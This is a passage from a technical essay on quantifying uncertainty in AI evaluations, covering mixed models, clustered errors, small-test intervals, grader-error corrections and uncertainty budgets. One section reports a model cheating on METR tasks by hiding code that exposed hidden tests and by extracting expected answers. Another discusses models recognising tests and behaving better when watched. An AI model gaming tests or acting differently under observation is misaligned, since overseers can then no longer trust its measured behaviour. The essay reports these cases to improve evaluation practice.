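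When a system answers each of 100 questions five times, the evaluator should average the answers to each question and then calculate the standard error from the 100 averages. It is an easy mistake to count the answers as 500 independent results. For the third system in the table, this would produce a standard error of 2.2 points, when the true figure for generalized accuracy is 4.9.

Miller argues that lowering the temperature to make the answers more consistent doesn't solve the problem either. In a true-or-false version of the evenly spread case, a temperature of zero would make the model always right on questions it had answered correctly more than half the time, and always wrong on the others. The total variance for a single run would stay the same, but all of it would come from differences between questions, which repeated runs cannot reduce. Lowering the temperature can also change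 the score.

### Generalized linear mixed models

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues also recommend analysing the individual answers with a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), which is common in other sciences but which few AI evaluators use. In its simplest form, the model is

ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *a* + *b*.

*P* is the chance that a given system answers a given question correctly, and *P*/(1 − *P*) is the odds of a correct answer. Taking the logarithm of the odds allows *a* and *b* to take any value while *P* stays between 0 and 1. The number *a* represents the system's ability, and *b* represents the ease of the question. The model is "mixed" because it treats each system's *a* as a fixed unknown but the *b* values as random draws from a bell curve centred on zero. Software finds the abilities and the width of the bell curve that best fit the recorded answers.

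For example, a system with *a* = 1.59 has an 83% chance of answering a question of average difficulty correctly. Its chance is 64% if the question is one unit harder and 93% if it is one unit easier. Its generalized accuracy is the average of these chances over the whole bell curve of question difficulty. If the curve has a standard deviation of 1, that average is about 79%, which is below 83% because the system loses more on hard questions than it gains on easy ones.

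This form of the model rests on several assumptions:

- The questions are a fair sample of the kind the evaluator wants to generalise to.
- Their ease, on the logarithmic scale, follows a bell curve.
- An easier question is easier by the same amount for every system.
- Once ability and ease are taken into account, the answers are independent of one another.

More elaborate versions can relax the third and fourth assumptions by adding terms, such as one for each group of related questions. The bell curve suits a benchmark whose tasks range gradually from easy to hard, but fits less well if systems always solve most of the tasks and never solve the rest.

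The NIST team tried the method on simulated data and on the answers of 22 leading language models to GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (multiple-choice questions in many languages). NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares three methods on GPQA-Diamond: the simple average with the usual standard error, repeated runs without a GLMM, and a GLMM. All three gave similar estimates of each model's accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, the simple method's intervals were much too wide. For generalized accuracy, its intervals were valid, but those from repeated runs were narrower and the GLMM's were the narrowest. NIST adds that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer could then truthfully say that its model did better on these questions, without having good evidence that it would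 do better on similar ones.

The GLMM also estimates each question's difficulty. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 models, while the question writers' difficulty labels had little to do with how hard the questions were for the models. A set of models averaged about 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, one made up of word problems about small tables and the other of judging whether arguments are logically valid. Compared with the logic task, results on the table task varied less between repeated runs but more between questions. An evaluator who wants a more precise score should therefore put more of the budget into new questions for the table task and more into repeated runs for the logic task.

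The narrower intervals depend on the extra assumptions. NIST claims better precision only for a well-specified GLMM, and says the method provides some ways to check the assumptions. All three benchmarks consist of questions with short, checkable answers, so the test provides little evidence about agents that work on one task for hours.

The choice of method can affect a study's conclusions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared reviews of scientific papers by AI systems and by human experts. In an analysis that first averaged the results for each paper, the difference in correctness between GPT-5.2 and the top-rated human had a p-value of 0.046, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no true difference.) A generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) of the individual review items gave a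 p-value below 0.001. The paper attributes the lower p-value to the GLMM's greater statistical power. This is plausible, but readers can judge it only if the report states which analysis it used.

Researchers have begun to use GLMMs for routine comparisons as well. Encarnación and colleagues asked GPT-5.3 Instant every question twelve times across their conditions, and their GLMM included a term for each question so that repeated answers did not count as independent. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) used a GLMM to compare versions of Google's Gemini, allowing for differences between tests and between items.

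### Questions that share a source

The formulas so far assume that one question's result carries no information about another's. This assumption fails when a benchmark has several questions about the same passage, because a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. For such benchmarks, Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which social scientists developed for this kind of data.

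The usual variance counts each question's deviation from the average score separately. The clustered version first adds up the deviations within each group, or cluster, and then squares the totals:

SE = (1/*n*) × √(sum over clusters of (sum of deviations in the cluster)²)

Suppose that the 100 questions in the earlier example covered 20 passages, with five questions each. The model got all five right on 15 passages, two on 4 passages, and none on the last one, for a total of 83 correct answers. At an accuracy of 83%, the expected number of correct answers per passage is 4.15. The deviations are +0.85 for 15 passages, −2.15 for 4 passages and −4.15 for one. Their squares add up to 46.55. Taking the square root and dividing by the 100 questions gives a standard error of 6.8 points instead of 3.8. The simple 95% interval widens from 76–90% to 70–96%. These 100 questions contain about as much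 information as 30 unrelated ones.

Miller calculated the clustered and usual standard errors for Anthropic's models on three real benchmarks. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the usual one 0.44, a factor of three. The factor was 1.9 on MGSM, which translates the same maths problems into several languages, and 1.1 on RACE-H, a reading test. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a software library for such calculations. It attributes the factor of three to repeated answers to the same question, but Miller's figure comes from different questions about shared passages.

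Evaluators can also predict the effect of clustering before they run a test. If each cluster has *m* questions, clustering multiplies the variance by about 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. Here *ρ* measures how similar the results within a cluster are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. In the passage example, *ρ* is about 0.6.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked such predictions against real results. One data set was GSM-Symbolic, which turns school maths problems into templates and makes variants by changing the names and numbers. For a small maths model, *ρ* was about 0.74. Over repeated draws, the model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points on tests with one problem from each of 100 templates, and 9.2 points on tests with ten variants of each of ten templates. Ordinary 95% intervals for the ten-template test contained the true score only about half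 the time. A team comparing two models on so few templates could see a ten-point gap due to chance.

On SWE-bench Verified, *ρ* was much lower, typically about 0.03, because two bugs in the same project have less in common than two variants of a maths problem. Even so, according to Qiu, 40 tasks from two projects are only about as informative as 26 picked at random from the whole benchmark.

Clustered methods need a reasonable number of clusters. Qiu tried resampling whole clusters, another way to allow for shared sources. The resulting 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two software projects, and never with one, since a single project gives no information about how projects differ. Qiu's remedy is to take *ρ* from earlier evaluations and multiply the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. This makes the interval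 about 2.8 times as wide for the ten-template test. The widened intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time for scores based on a single attempt, but as little as 76% of the time for success in any of 16 attempts, so evaluators can't yet rely on the correction for scores of the second kind. They also need to choose the earlier evaluations carefully, because *ρ* differs between systems.

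### Small test sets

Many recent benchmarks are small because experts have to write and check each task. Some have only 15 or 20 questions, and larger benchmarks often have separate scores for categories with only a few questions. With so few questions, the simple interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score can be badly wrong. The table compares it with three alternatives, with values rounded to whole percentages.

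| Result | Simple formula | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83 of 100 | 76–90% | 74–89% | 74–90% | 74–89% |
| 14 of 15 | 81–106% | 70–99% | 68–100% | 70–98% |
| 15 of 15 | 100–100% | 80–100% | 78–100% | 79–100% |

The simple formula is unreliable for small tests when the true share is close to 0 or 100%, because the scores do not form a symmetrical bell curve. It can give an accuracy of 106%, which is impossible. The formula also calculates its standard error from the observed share, so a lucky score near 100% makes the result look more precise as well as better. A score of 15 out of 15 gives an estimated standard error of zero, although it does not prove that the model never makes mistakes.

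Bowyer and colleagues picked 100 true accuracies uniformly at random between 0 and 100% and simulated 200 tests for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the simple 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and they contained it less often in smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed answers thousands of times, also contained the true accuracy less than 95% of the time. If a model answers all 15 questions in a test correctly, every resample also has 15 correct answers, so the bootstrap interval has zero width.

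For a single score on unrelated questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one. The Bayesian calculation starts from a prior, which is an assumption about the accuracy before the test. With a uniform prior, which treats all values from 0 to 100% as equally likely, *S* correct answers out of *N* give a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + *S* and 1 + *N* − *S*. The interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. The Clopper-Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true accuracy, but it is usually wider than necessary. It may suit a safety case in which overconfidence is worse than an interval that is too wide.

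In the simulations, clustered standard errors also produced intervals that were too narrow for small tests with related questions, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every test size. The comparison favoured the Bayesian method somewhat, because the simulated data came from the same distributions that the method assumed. When Bowyer and colleagues reran their experiments with data that did not match the prior, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the simple ones.

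Miller recommends the central limit theorem for tests with many questions and sees little need for the bootstrap in ordinary cases. Bowyer and colleagues agree that the simple formula works for thousands of questions. They deliberately don't name a size at which it becomes safe, because that depends on the data, and they argue that the better methods are just as easy to use and no worse on large tests. For a score of 83 out of 100, the choice of method moves the ends of the interval by only about a point. Clustering can matter far more at that size, as the passage example shows.

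Similar statistical models can also improve estimates from a few repeated runs. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) fits a mixture of Beta distributions to a fixed system's results and reports that estimates from five runs per task closely follow a reference based on 80.

### What a statement of uncertainty has to contain

Published error bars often lack a clear label. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, a newsletter post, gives the example of Scale AI, whose leaderboard calls its margins only a "range". Anthropic has described some of its error bars as coming from "bootstrap sampling within problems", without saying whether they are standard errors or confidence intervals. A 95% confidence interval is nearly twice as wide as a bar of one standard error on either side. If a score of 83% has a standard error of 4 points, the one-standard-error bar runs from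 79% to 87%, which is a confidence interval of only about 68%. Readers who take it for a 95% interval will be too confident in the score.

A checklist for authors in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) asks them to name the sources of variation behind their error bars, the method of calculation and its assumptions, and to say whether the bars are standard deviations or standard errors. For an evaluation of an AI system, the statement needs to include:

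- the variation it covers, such as the choice of questions, the randomness of the model's answers, or both, and therefore whether it concerns benchmark or generalized accuracy;
- the formula or procedure, with any assumptions about how the questions are related;
- the number of questions, the number of clusters if there are any, and the number of runs per question;
- the confidence level.

All of this fits into a few lines:

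> The model answered 83 of 100 questions correctly (83%; 95% Wilson interval, 74% to 89%). The evaluators drew the questions independently and at random from a larger pool and ran the model once on each. The interval estimates accuracy on the whole pool and accounts for chance variation in the choice of questions and in the model's answers.

This interval would be wrong if the 100 questions had come from 20 passages, because they would not be independent draws. The statement includes the claim that the evaluators drew the questions independently, so a critic can see which claim to challenge.

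## Uncertainty that more data does not remove

Testing on more tasks narrows the confidence interval around a score but does not correct errors in the grading. Suppose an AI system correctly solves 80% of a pool of bug-repair tasks, and the grader accepts every correct repair plus one in ten incorrect ones. The score will average 82%. With 400 tasks, the 95% confidence interval around that score runs from about 78% to 86%, which includes the true value, but with 40,000 tasks it runs from 81.6% to 82.4%, which does not.

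A systematic error stays the same when someone repeats a test in the same way, and sampling intervals do not include it. JCGM expects anyone who recognises a significant systematic effect to estimate its size and correct the result. The correction is an estimate, so it adds uncertainty too.

### Type A and Type B

JCGM sorts uncertainty by how people estimate it. A Type A evaluation applies statistics to repeated observations, which is how evaluators get the standard error of a test score. A Type B evaluation uses "scientific judgement" based on other knowledge, such as earlier measurements, a manufacturer's specifications or experience with similar instruments. Both types produce a standard deviation, called a standard uncertainty, so evaluators can combine the results.

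JCGM warns against equating Type A with random error and Type B with systematic error. In the bug-repair example, the grader's leniency is a systematic error, but the evaluators estimated it from a sample, so their evaluation of it is Type A. They read 50 accepted repairs and judged 2 of them to be wrong, which suggests that a score of 83% is 3.3 points too high, with a standard error of 2.3 points.

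For Type B, JCGM explains how to turn a judgement into a standard uncertainty. If someone can say only that a value lies within a distance *a* of the best estimate, and has no reason to prefer any part of that range, the standard uncertainty is *a*/√3. If they assume a bell curve and think there is an even chance that the value lies within *a* of the best estimate, the standard uncertainty is 1.48*a*. In JCGM's example, a machinist gives even odds that a part is between 10.07 and 10.15 mm long, so *a* is 0.04 mm and the standard uncertainty is about 0.06 mm.

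An evaluator can do the same with a suspicion that a model saw some of the test tasks in training. Suppose that, after looking at how similar models did on old and newly written problems, the bug-repair evaluators think there is an even chance that this raised the old version's score by between 1 and 5 points. They subtract the midpoint, 3 points, which leaves 80%. The standard uncertainty of the correction is 1.48 × 2, or 3.0 points. The sampling error was 1.9 points. Independent uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

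√(1.9² + 3.0²) = 3.5 points

Doubling this gives a range of about 73% to 87%, compared with 79% to 87% for the uncorrected score and its sampling error alone.

The range of 1 to 5 points is a judgement, but because it is printed in the report, a critic can argue for a different range and redo the sum. Leaving contamination out would also be a judgement, since it treats the effect as exactly zero. JCGM adds that a Type B evaluation can be as reliable as a Type A one, especially when the Type A evaluation rests on few observations. For example, a standard deviation calculated from ten readings is itself uncertain by about 24%. JCGM still recommends using data as far as possible, and collecting more when a judged range contributes much of the total uncertainty. In this example, the evaluators would do better to write new tasks than to run more of the old ones.

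### Grader error

Many safety evaluations estimate how often a model breaks a rule, for example by giving instructions for a crime. Another language model usually reads the outputs and flags the violations. Its sensitivity is the share of real violations that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that it flags by mistake. The rate it reports is

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate.

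The table shows what happens with 10,000 outputs, a true violation rate of 2% and a sensitivity of 95%.

| | 5% false positives | 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Real violations flagged | 190 of 200 | 190 of 200 |
| Harmless outputs flagged | 490 of 9,800 | 98 of 9,800 |
| Observed violation rate | 6.8% | 2.9% |

If 2% of outputs are violations, a grader that is right 95% of the time on both violations and harmless outputs will flag about 6.8% of outputs, more than three times the true rate. Nearly three quarters of those flags are false alarms, because harmless outputs are so much more common than violations. The usual 95% interval for the observed rate, 6.3% to 7.3%, is far above the true rate.

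Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect grader overstates low true rates and understates high ones. If the grader's false positive and false negative rates are both 5%, the errors cancel out at a true rate of 50%. When the rate being measured is the share of correct answers, a lenient grader can therefore overstate a weak model's score and understate a strong one's, which shrinks the gap between them.

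If evaluators know both error rates, they can solve the equation for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For the grader with 5% false positives, this is (6.8 − 5) / (95 − 5), or 2%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. If chance pushes the observed rate below the false-positive rate, the formula gives a negative number. Lee and colleagues' method replaces it with zero.

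To find the error rates, people have to label a validation set, which must include both real violations and harmless outputs. The standard error of the corrected rate then has three sources: the test itself, the estimated false-positive rate and the estimated sensitivity. Writing *p* for the observed rate, *θ* for the true rate, *s* for sensitivity and *f* for the false-positive rate, Lee and colleagues' formula for the variance is

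[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *θ*² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* − *f*)²

Here *n* is the number of test outputs, *m*₀ is the number of harmless outputs in the validation set, and *m*₁ is the number of violations in it.

With 200 harmless outputs and 100 violations in the validation set, the corrected rate of 2% has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the evaluators can't rule out zero. Almost all of this error comes from uncertainty about the false-positive rate. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take about 3,300 labelled harmless outputs, or about 500 if the grader's false-positive rate were only 1%. Labelling more violations would hardly reduce it. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with a small pilot set and then choosing the mix of labels that narrows the interval most.

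Correcting the grader's figure may not be worthwhile when violations are rare. If people labelled 3,400 randomly chosen outputs from the test itself, the evaluators could estimate the 2% rate from those labels alone, with a standard error of about a quarter of a percentage point. They could also have people read all 680 flagged outputs to remove false alarms, and a random sample of the rest to look for missed violations. The correction makes more sense if a large labelled set already exists. All these methods assume that the human labels are correct, as do Lee and colleagues.

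*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* applies such a correction to GPT-5.4's judgements of whether pairs of comments from different reviewers made similar points. On pairs with known answers, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used these rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs, and calculated the uncertainty by resampling the papers and the two error rates 10,000 times. They needed to resample the error rates because three mistakes on 94 dissimilar pairs are compatible with a false-positive rate anywhere from about 1% to 9%. The correction assumes that GPT-5.4 makes mistakes equally often on all 65,704 pairs.

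That assumption is riskier in comparisons. Suppose two versions both break a rule 2% of the time, but the new one words its refusals more clearly, so the grader's false-positive rate is 5% for the old version and 3% for the new one. The observed rate falls from 6.8% to 4.8% although the true violation rate is the same. Correcting both figures with the old version's 5% makes the error worse, because it puts the new version's rate slightly below zero.

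Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which a shared correction produced a confident estimate that the less accurate of two models was more accurate. He compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, two small open models, on questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. He measured grader quality as sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. The shared correction divides by this score, so a low value magnifies any difference in how the grader treats the two models. The graders did better on maths. Fiedler recommends reporting the quality measure for each model separately, with an interval, before relying on a corrected comparison.

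### Faulty tasks, familiar tasks and weak elicitation

Even a perfect grader will mark some answers wrongly if the answer key has mistakes. MMLU, an older set of multiple-choice questions, has errors in about 6.5% of its items. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that no model can honestly score much above 93% on it. Leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, so a gap between two of them may reflect little more than noise and faulty questions. Faults matter even more when the aim is to show that a system is highly reliable. METR (2026) noted in January that if 2% of tasks are broken, no model can demonstrate 99% reliability at any task length, whatever the statistical method.

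Comparing scores on old and newly written items shows the effect of contamination only if the new items are equally difficult, which is hard to establish. If no new items exist, the evaluator may know only the direction of the error. Contamination almost always makes a capability score too high.

Weak elicitation has the opposite effect. In late 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in all 12 of its attempts. The UK AI Security Institute had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released that year would manage it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute stressed that the results show the model's minimum capabilities and that the upper limit is probably higher. A sampling interval for 12 successes in 12 attempts is about 76% to 100%, but it applies only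 to this network and set-up, not to better tools or a harder target. An accurate report would therefore present the result as a lower bound on the model's capability.

Elicitation can change a score far more than sampling error does. On ARC-AGI-3, an earlier Astra model's scores differed by 37 points between two harnesses. Evaluators who have tried several harnesses can report the spread, but those who have tried only one can describe the effort that went into it and have no data on how the model would score with a better harness.

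### Time horizons and cheating

Cheating can have an even larger effect, as METR found when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task it is predicted to complete with a given reliability, where length is the time a human expert needs. A 50% time horizon of two hours means the agent should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours. The agent may take much less time than the expert, or more.

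*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. METR first times human experts on software tasks ranging from a few seconds to many hours. It then runs each model on the same tasks, about eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Finally, it fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success *P* from the logarithm of the human time *t*:

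ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *a* − *b* log₂(*t*)

The constant *a* describes how well the model does on short tasks, and *b* describes how quickly its chance of success falls each time the task length doubles. The 50% horizon is the length at which the right-hand side is zero, or 2^(*a*/*b*). With an invented horizon of eight hours and *b* = 0.6, the model would have an 86% chance of success on one-hour tasks and a 35% chance on sixteen-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about 1.6 hours.

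METR needs both long tasks that the model fails and shorter ones that it solves to estimate accurately the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The suite has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate in early 2026 had a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

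METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

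| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Attempt discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. An estimate of more than 270 hours is far longer than the longest task in the suite, so it depends almost entirely on extending the curve. METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

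METR calculated each interval with the scoring rule held fixed, so no single interval covers the spread from 11.3 to over 270 hours. The interval of 5 to 40 hours shows how much the result might vary with other tasks of the same kind if cheating always counts as failure. Resampling those results does not change how cheating attempts are scored. Ten times as many tasks would narrow each interval around its own estimate but would not close the gap between the estimates.

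The three rules also measure different things. Counting cheating as failure measures what the model achieves within the rules. This may understate its ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it properly. Counting cheating as success measures what the model achieves by any means available, which may interest someone worried about a break-in but is a poor measure of its programming skill. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating would give a fair estimate of honest performance only if cheating were unrelated to difficulty. A model may well cheat more on tasks it finds hard, which would make the estimate too high. Averaging the three results would not measure anything in particular.

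METR's post is still informative. METR used OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. This resembles a Type B evaluation, although METR did not turn the judgement into a number. Readers therefore have to trust METR more than they would for a calculated result. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

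### When the model recognises the test

Some models notice that they are in a test. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of such awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will have a lower violation rate in the test than in use.

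When a model behaves better in tests it recognises, evaluators can rarely correct the measured violation rate, because they would need to know what share of the tests it recognised. Suppose that a model recognises a share *w* of the tests and never breaks a rule in those. If it never mistakes real use for a test, its violation rate in use is the test rate divided by 1 − *w*. A test rate of 2% would then mean 4% in use if the model recognises half the tests, and 20% if it recognises nine in ten. Evaluators can count the transcripts in which the model writes that it may be in a test, but it may also recognise tests without mentioning it. More test runs would make the 2% estimate more precise but would not reveal *w*.

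METR considers GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it shows that OpenAI's monitoring can catch such behaviour. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. A better score would then be ambiguous, and only deeper access to the developer's internal systems could help determine what it meant.

### From the test to ordinary use

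A model may also behave differently in use because real users and real work differ from the test. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks. In 166 of them, or 79%, the main or only result is a pass/fail rate, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. Only 36 distinguish between levels of harm, and 14 of those justify the levels. Most of these benchmarks would give the same score to a model that insults one user in a hundred and a model that helps one user in a hundred build a weapon.

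Yu and colleagues object to reading such a rate as the probability of harm in use. It is the frequency of failure on a particular set of prompts, and the benchmark's makers chose how many prompts of each kind to include. In 143 of the benchmarks, the model answers isolated prompts, while people often have long conversations with it. The review's counts come from hand coding and are presented as trends rather than precise measurements, but a figure of 79% would still show a trend even if there were many coding mistakes.

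They suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. For Claude 3 Haiku, an older model from Anthropic, refusal rates in four categories ranged from 81% to 98%. The model answered 2.2% of requests related to self-harm, which made up 0.05% of real conversations, so the estimate is about 1 failure in 100,000 conversations. It answered 15.2% of requests for sexual content, which made up 5.9% of conversations, so the estimate is about 900 in 100,000. The paper gives about 120 in 100,000 for sexual content, which doesn't match its own formula, and its figure for violence and extremism is also wrong. Even with the corrected figures, similar refusal rates can go with very different numbers of failures in use. The method assumes that the test prompts resemble what users ask in each category.

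Capability tests have a similar gap. Most benchmark tasks are self-contained and easy to check, as Lee points out, whereas office work often involves other people and changing goals. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that agents inside those companies succeed only on much shorter tasks than benchmark-based forecasts imply. The companies' figures come from everyday use rather than a controlled test, so the choice of tasks and the definition of success may account for part of the difference. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

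### An uncertainty budget

Metrologists list the sources of uncertainty in a table called an uncertainty budget. In March, METR (2026) published something close to one for its time horizons. METR says that the choice of tasks often changes an estimate by a factor of two in either direction, and that other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. It also lists a possible difference between public and private tasks.

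The budget below is for an invented evaluation of 10,000 outputs, in which a grader flagged 6.8%. Correcting for the grader's 5% false positive rate and 95% sensitivity gives a violation rate of 2%. People labelled 2,000 harmless outputs and 100 violations to estimate those error rates. The evaluators judged that mistakes in these labels could move the corrected rate by at most 0.6 percentage points either way.

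| Source | Type | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of prompts and randomness of the answers | A | 0.28 points |
| Estimate of the grader's false-positive rate | A | 0.53 points |
| Estimate of the grader's sensitivity | A | 0.05 points |
| Mistakes in the human labels | B | 0.6/√3 = 0.35 points |
| **Combined** | | **0.70 points** |

Doubling the combined figure gives a range of 0.6% to 3.4%. The calculation assumes that the components are independent and that none is counted twice. For example, if the grader's verdicts vary from run to run, the spread of the observed scores already includes that variation, so adding it separately would count it twice.

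The evaluators could not put a defensible number on the remaining sources, so they described them.

| Source | Likely effect on the reported rate | Evidence so far | Check that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts seen in training | Too low | 60% of the prompts were public before the model's training ended | Write new prompts of the same kind |
| Weak elicitation | Too low for determined attackers | One tester spent two days trying to get round the refusals | Give a specialist team a month |
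| Recognition of the test | Too low | The model mentioned a test in 300 of 10,000 transcripts | Compare with monitored real conversations |
| Single prompts instead of conversations | Unknown, probably too low | None | Test conversations of 20 turns |

The second table departs from JCGM's method, which calls for a standard deviation for every component. An evaluator should move a source into the first table as soon as they can defend even a wide range for it. A made-up range for test recognition would look more rigorous than the description, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. All four descriptions suggest that the reported rate is too low, so the evidence supports "about 2% on these prompts" much better than "below 3.4% in use".

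### Whether described uncertainties are excuses

A sceptic could say that anyone can list worries in a report and still claim whatever they like. The review by Yu and colleagues gives this objection some support, since it found that uncertainty is acknowledged for 198 of the 210 benchmarks, but typically in disclaimers. A developer can also choose the worries that suit it, blaming the grader when the violation rate is high and weak elicitation when a capability score is low.

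A statement like "results may not generalise" deserves this suspicion, because no finding could contradict it and it has no effect on the claim. The entries in the second table are different because evidence could show them to be wrong. For example, if specialists spend a month on the model and get no more violations than the tester did in two days, the evaluators were wrong about elicitation. Evaluators can also write down the likely sources of error before they see the result, which makes it harder to invent an excuse afterwards.

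If an evaluator describes a source of error that could reverse the conclusion, they also have to weaken the conclusion or check whether the error does reverse it. METR explained that its result depended on how it treated cheating, and therefore did not claim to have a robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol. If it had published only "11.3 hours (5 to 40)", the result would have looked better but misled more people.

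A dishonest evaluator can still leave the most damaging entry out of an uncertainty budget. Calculated uncertainties have the same weakness because someone still decides which components to include, and JCGM acknowledges that the quality of any stated uncertainty depends partly on the integrity of the people who assign it. But a critic is more likely to notice a missing source of uncertainty in an itemized budget than in a single pair of error bars.

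## Why undeclared methods spoil comparisons between versions

An uncertainty budget covers one score. Comparing two scores adds another source of uncertainty, because the evaluators may have changed the method between tests.

Let S(version, method) be the average score that a version would get under a given method if the supply of questions were unlimited. Suppose evaluators tested the old version with method 1 and the new version with method 2. They then observe

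observed change = [S(new, 2) − S(old, 2)] + [S(old, 2) − S(old, 1)] + chance.

The change in the system is S(new, 2) − S(old, 2), the difference between the two versions' scores under the new method. The change in method is S(old, 2) − S(old, 1), the amount the new method alone would have moved the old version's score. These add up to S(new, 2) − S(old, 1), because S(old, 2) cancels out. The published scores estimate S(new, 2) and S(old, 1), but nobody has measured S(old, 2), so readers can't separate the two changes. A rise from 83% to 87% could be four points from a better system, or one point from the system and three from a better harness. The system could also have become six points worse while the new harness added ten. Asking more questions reduces only the chance error, so even a million questions would give a precise estimate of the combined change but not of either part.

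The argument depends on the assumptions that the method may have changed, that the change may matter, and that readers cannot otherwise work out its size, each of which can be wrong.

An undeclared method doesn't spoil a comparison if it was the same for both versions. Evaluators can ensure this by running both in the same week with the same harness, prompts, budget and grader, and they can say so without describing any of them. A comparison therefore needs less disclosure than a score does. But readers do need to be told that the method stayed the same, because methods also change by accident. For example, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that xAI's Grok 4 solved one of 48 problems (2%) in July 2025. These are unpublished, research-level maths problems, the hardest in FrontierMath. Network errors and time-outs interrupted eight of the other attempts, which generally counted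 as wrong. With a better connection, Grok 4 might have scored up to 19%, so a successor could have gained 17 points without being any better at maths.

A change of method may also have no effect. In Epoch AI's tests of gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, for example, different prompts made no more difference than noise. But people know this only because someone named the settings and tried them. Likewise, readers can work out a limit on the effect of excluded tasks only if the report includes the number excluded.

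### Whether a large gap must be real

Even a forty-point gap between versions can come from a change in method. Sampling luck can't plausibly produce a gap that large on a test of 1,000 questions, but the effect of method has no general limit. On ARC-AGI-3, changing the harness alone moved Astra's score by 80 points at low reasoning effort. If a developer reported a rise of that size on this benchmark without stating the harness, readers could not tell whether the model had changed at all.

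On a small test, chance alone can produce a large gap. In Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 7 of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI has access to (25%) and 11 of the 20 that Epoch AI keeps private (55%). Epoch AI says that this 30-point difference is not statistically significant. Fisher's exact test, which works for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.07. The simple formula for large samples gives about 0.03, so someone who used it would have called the difference significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

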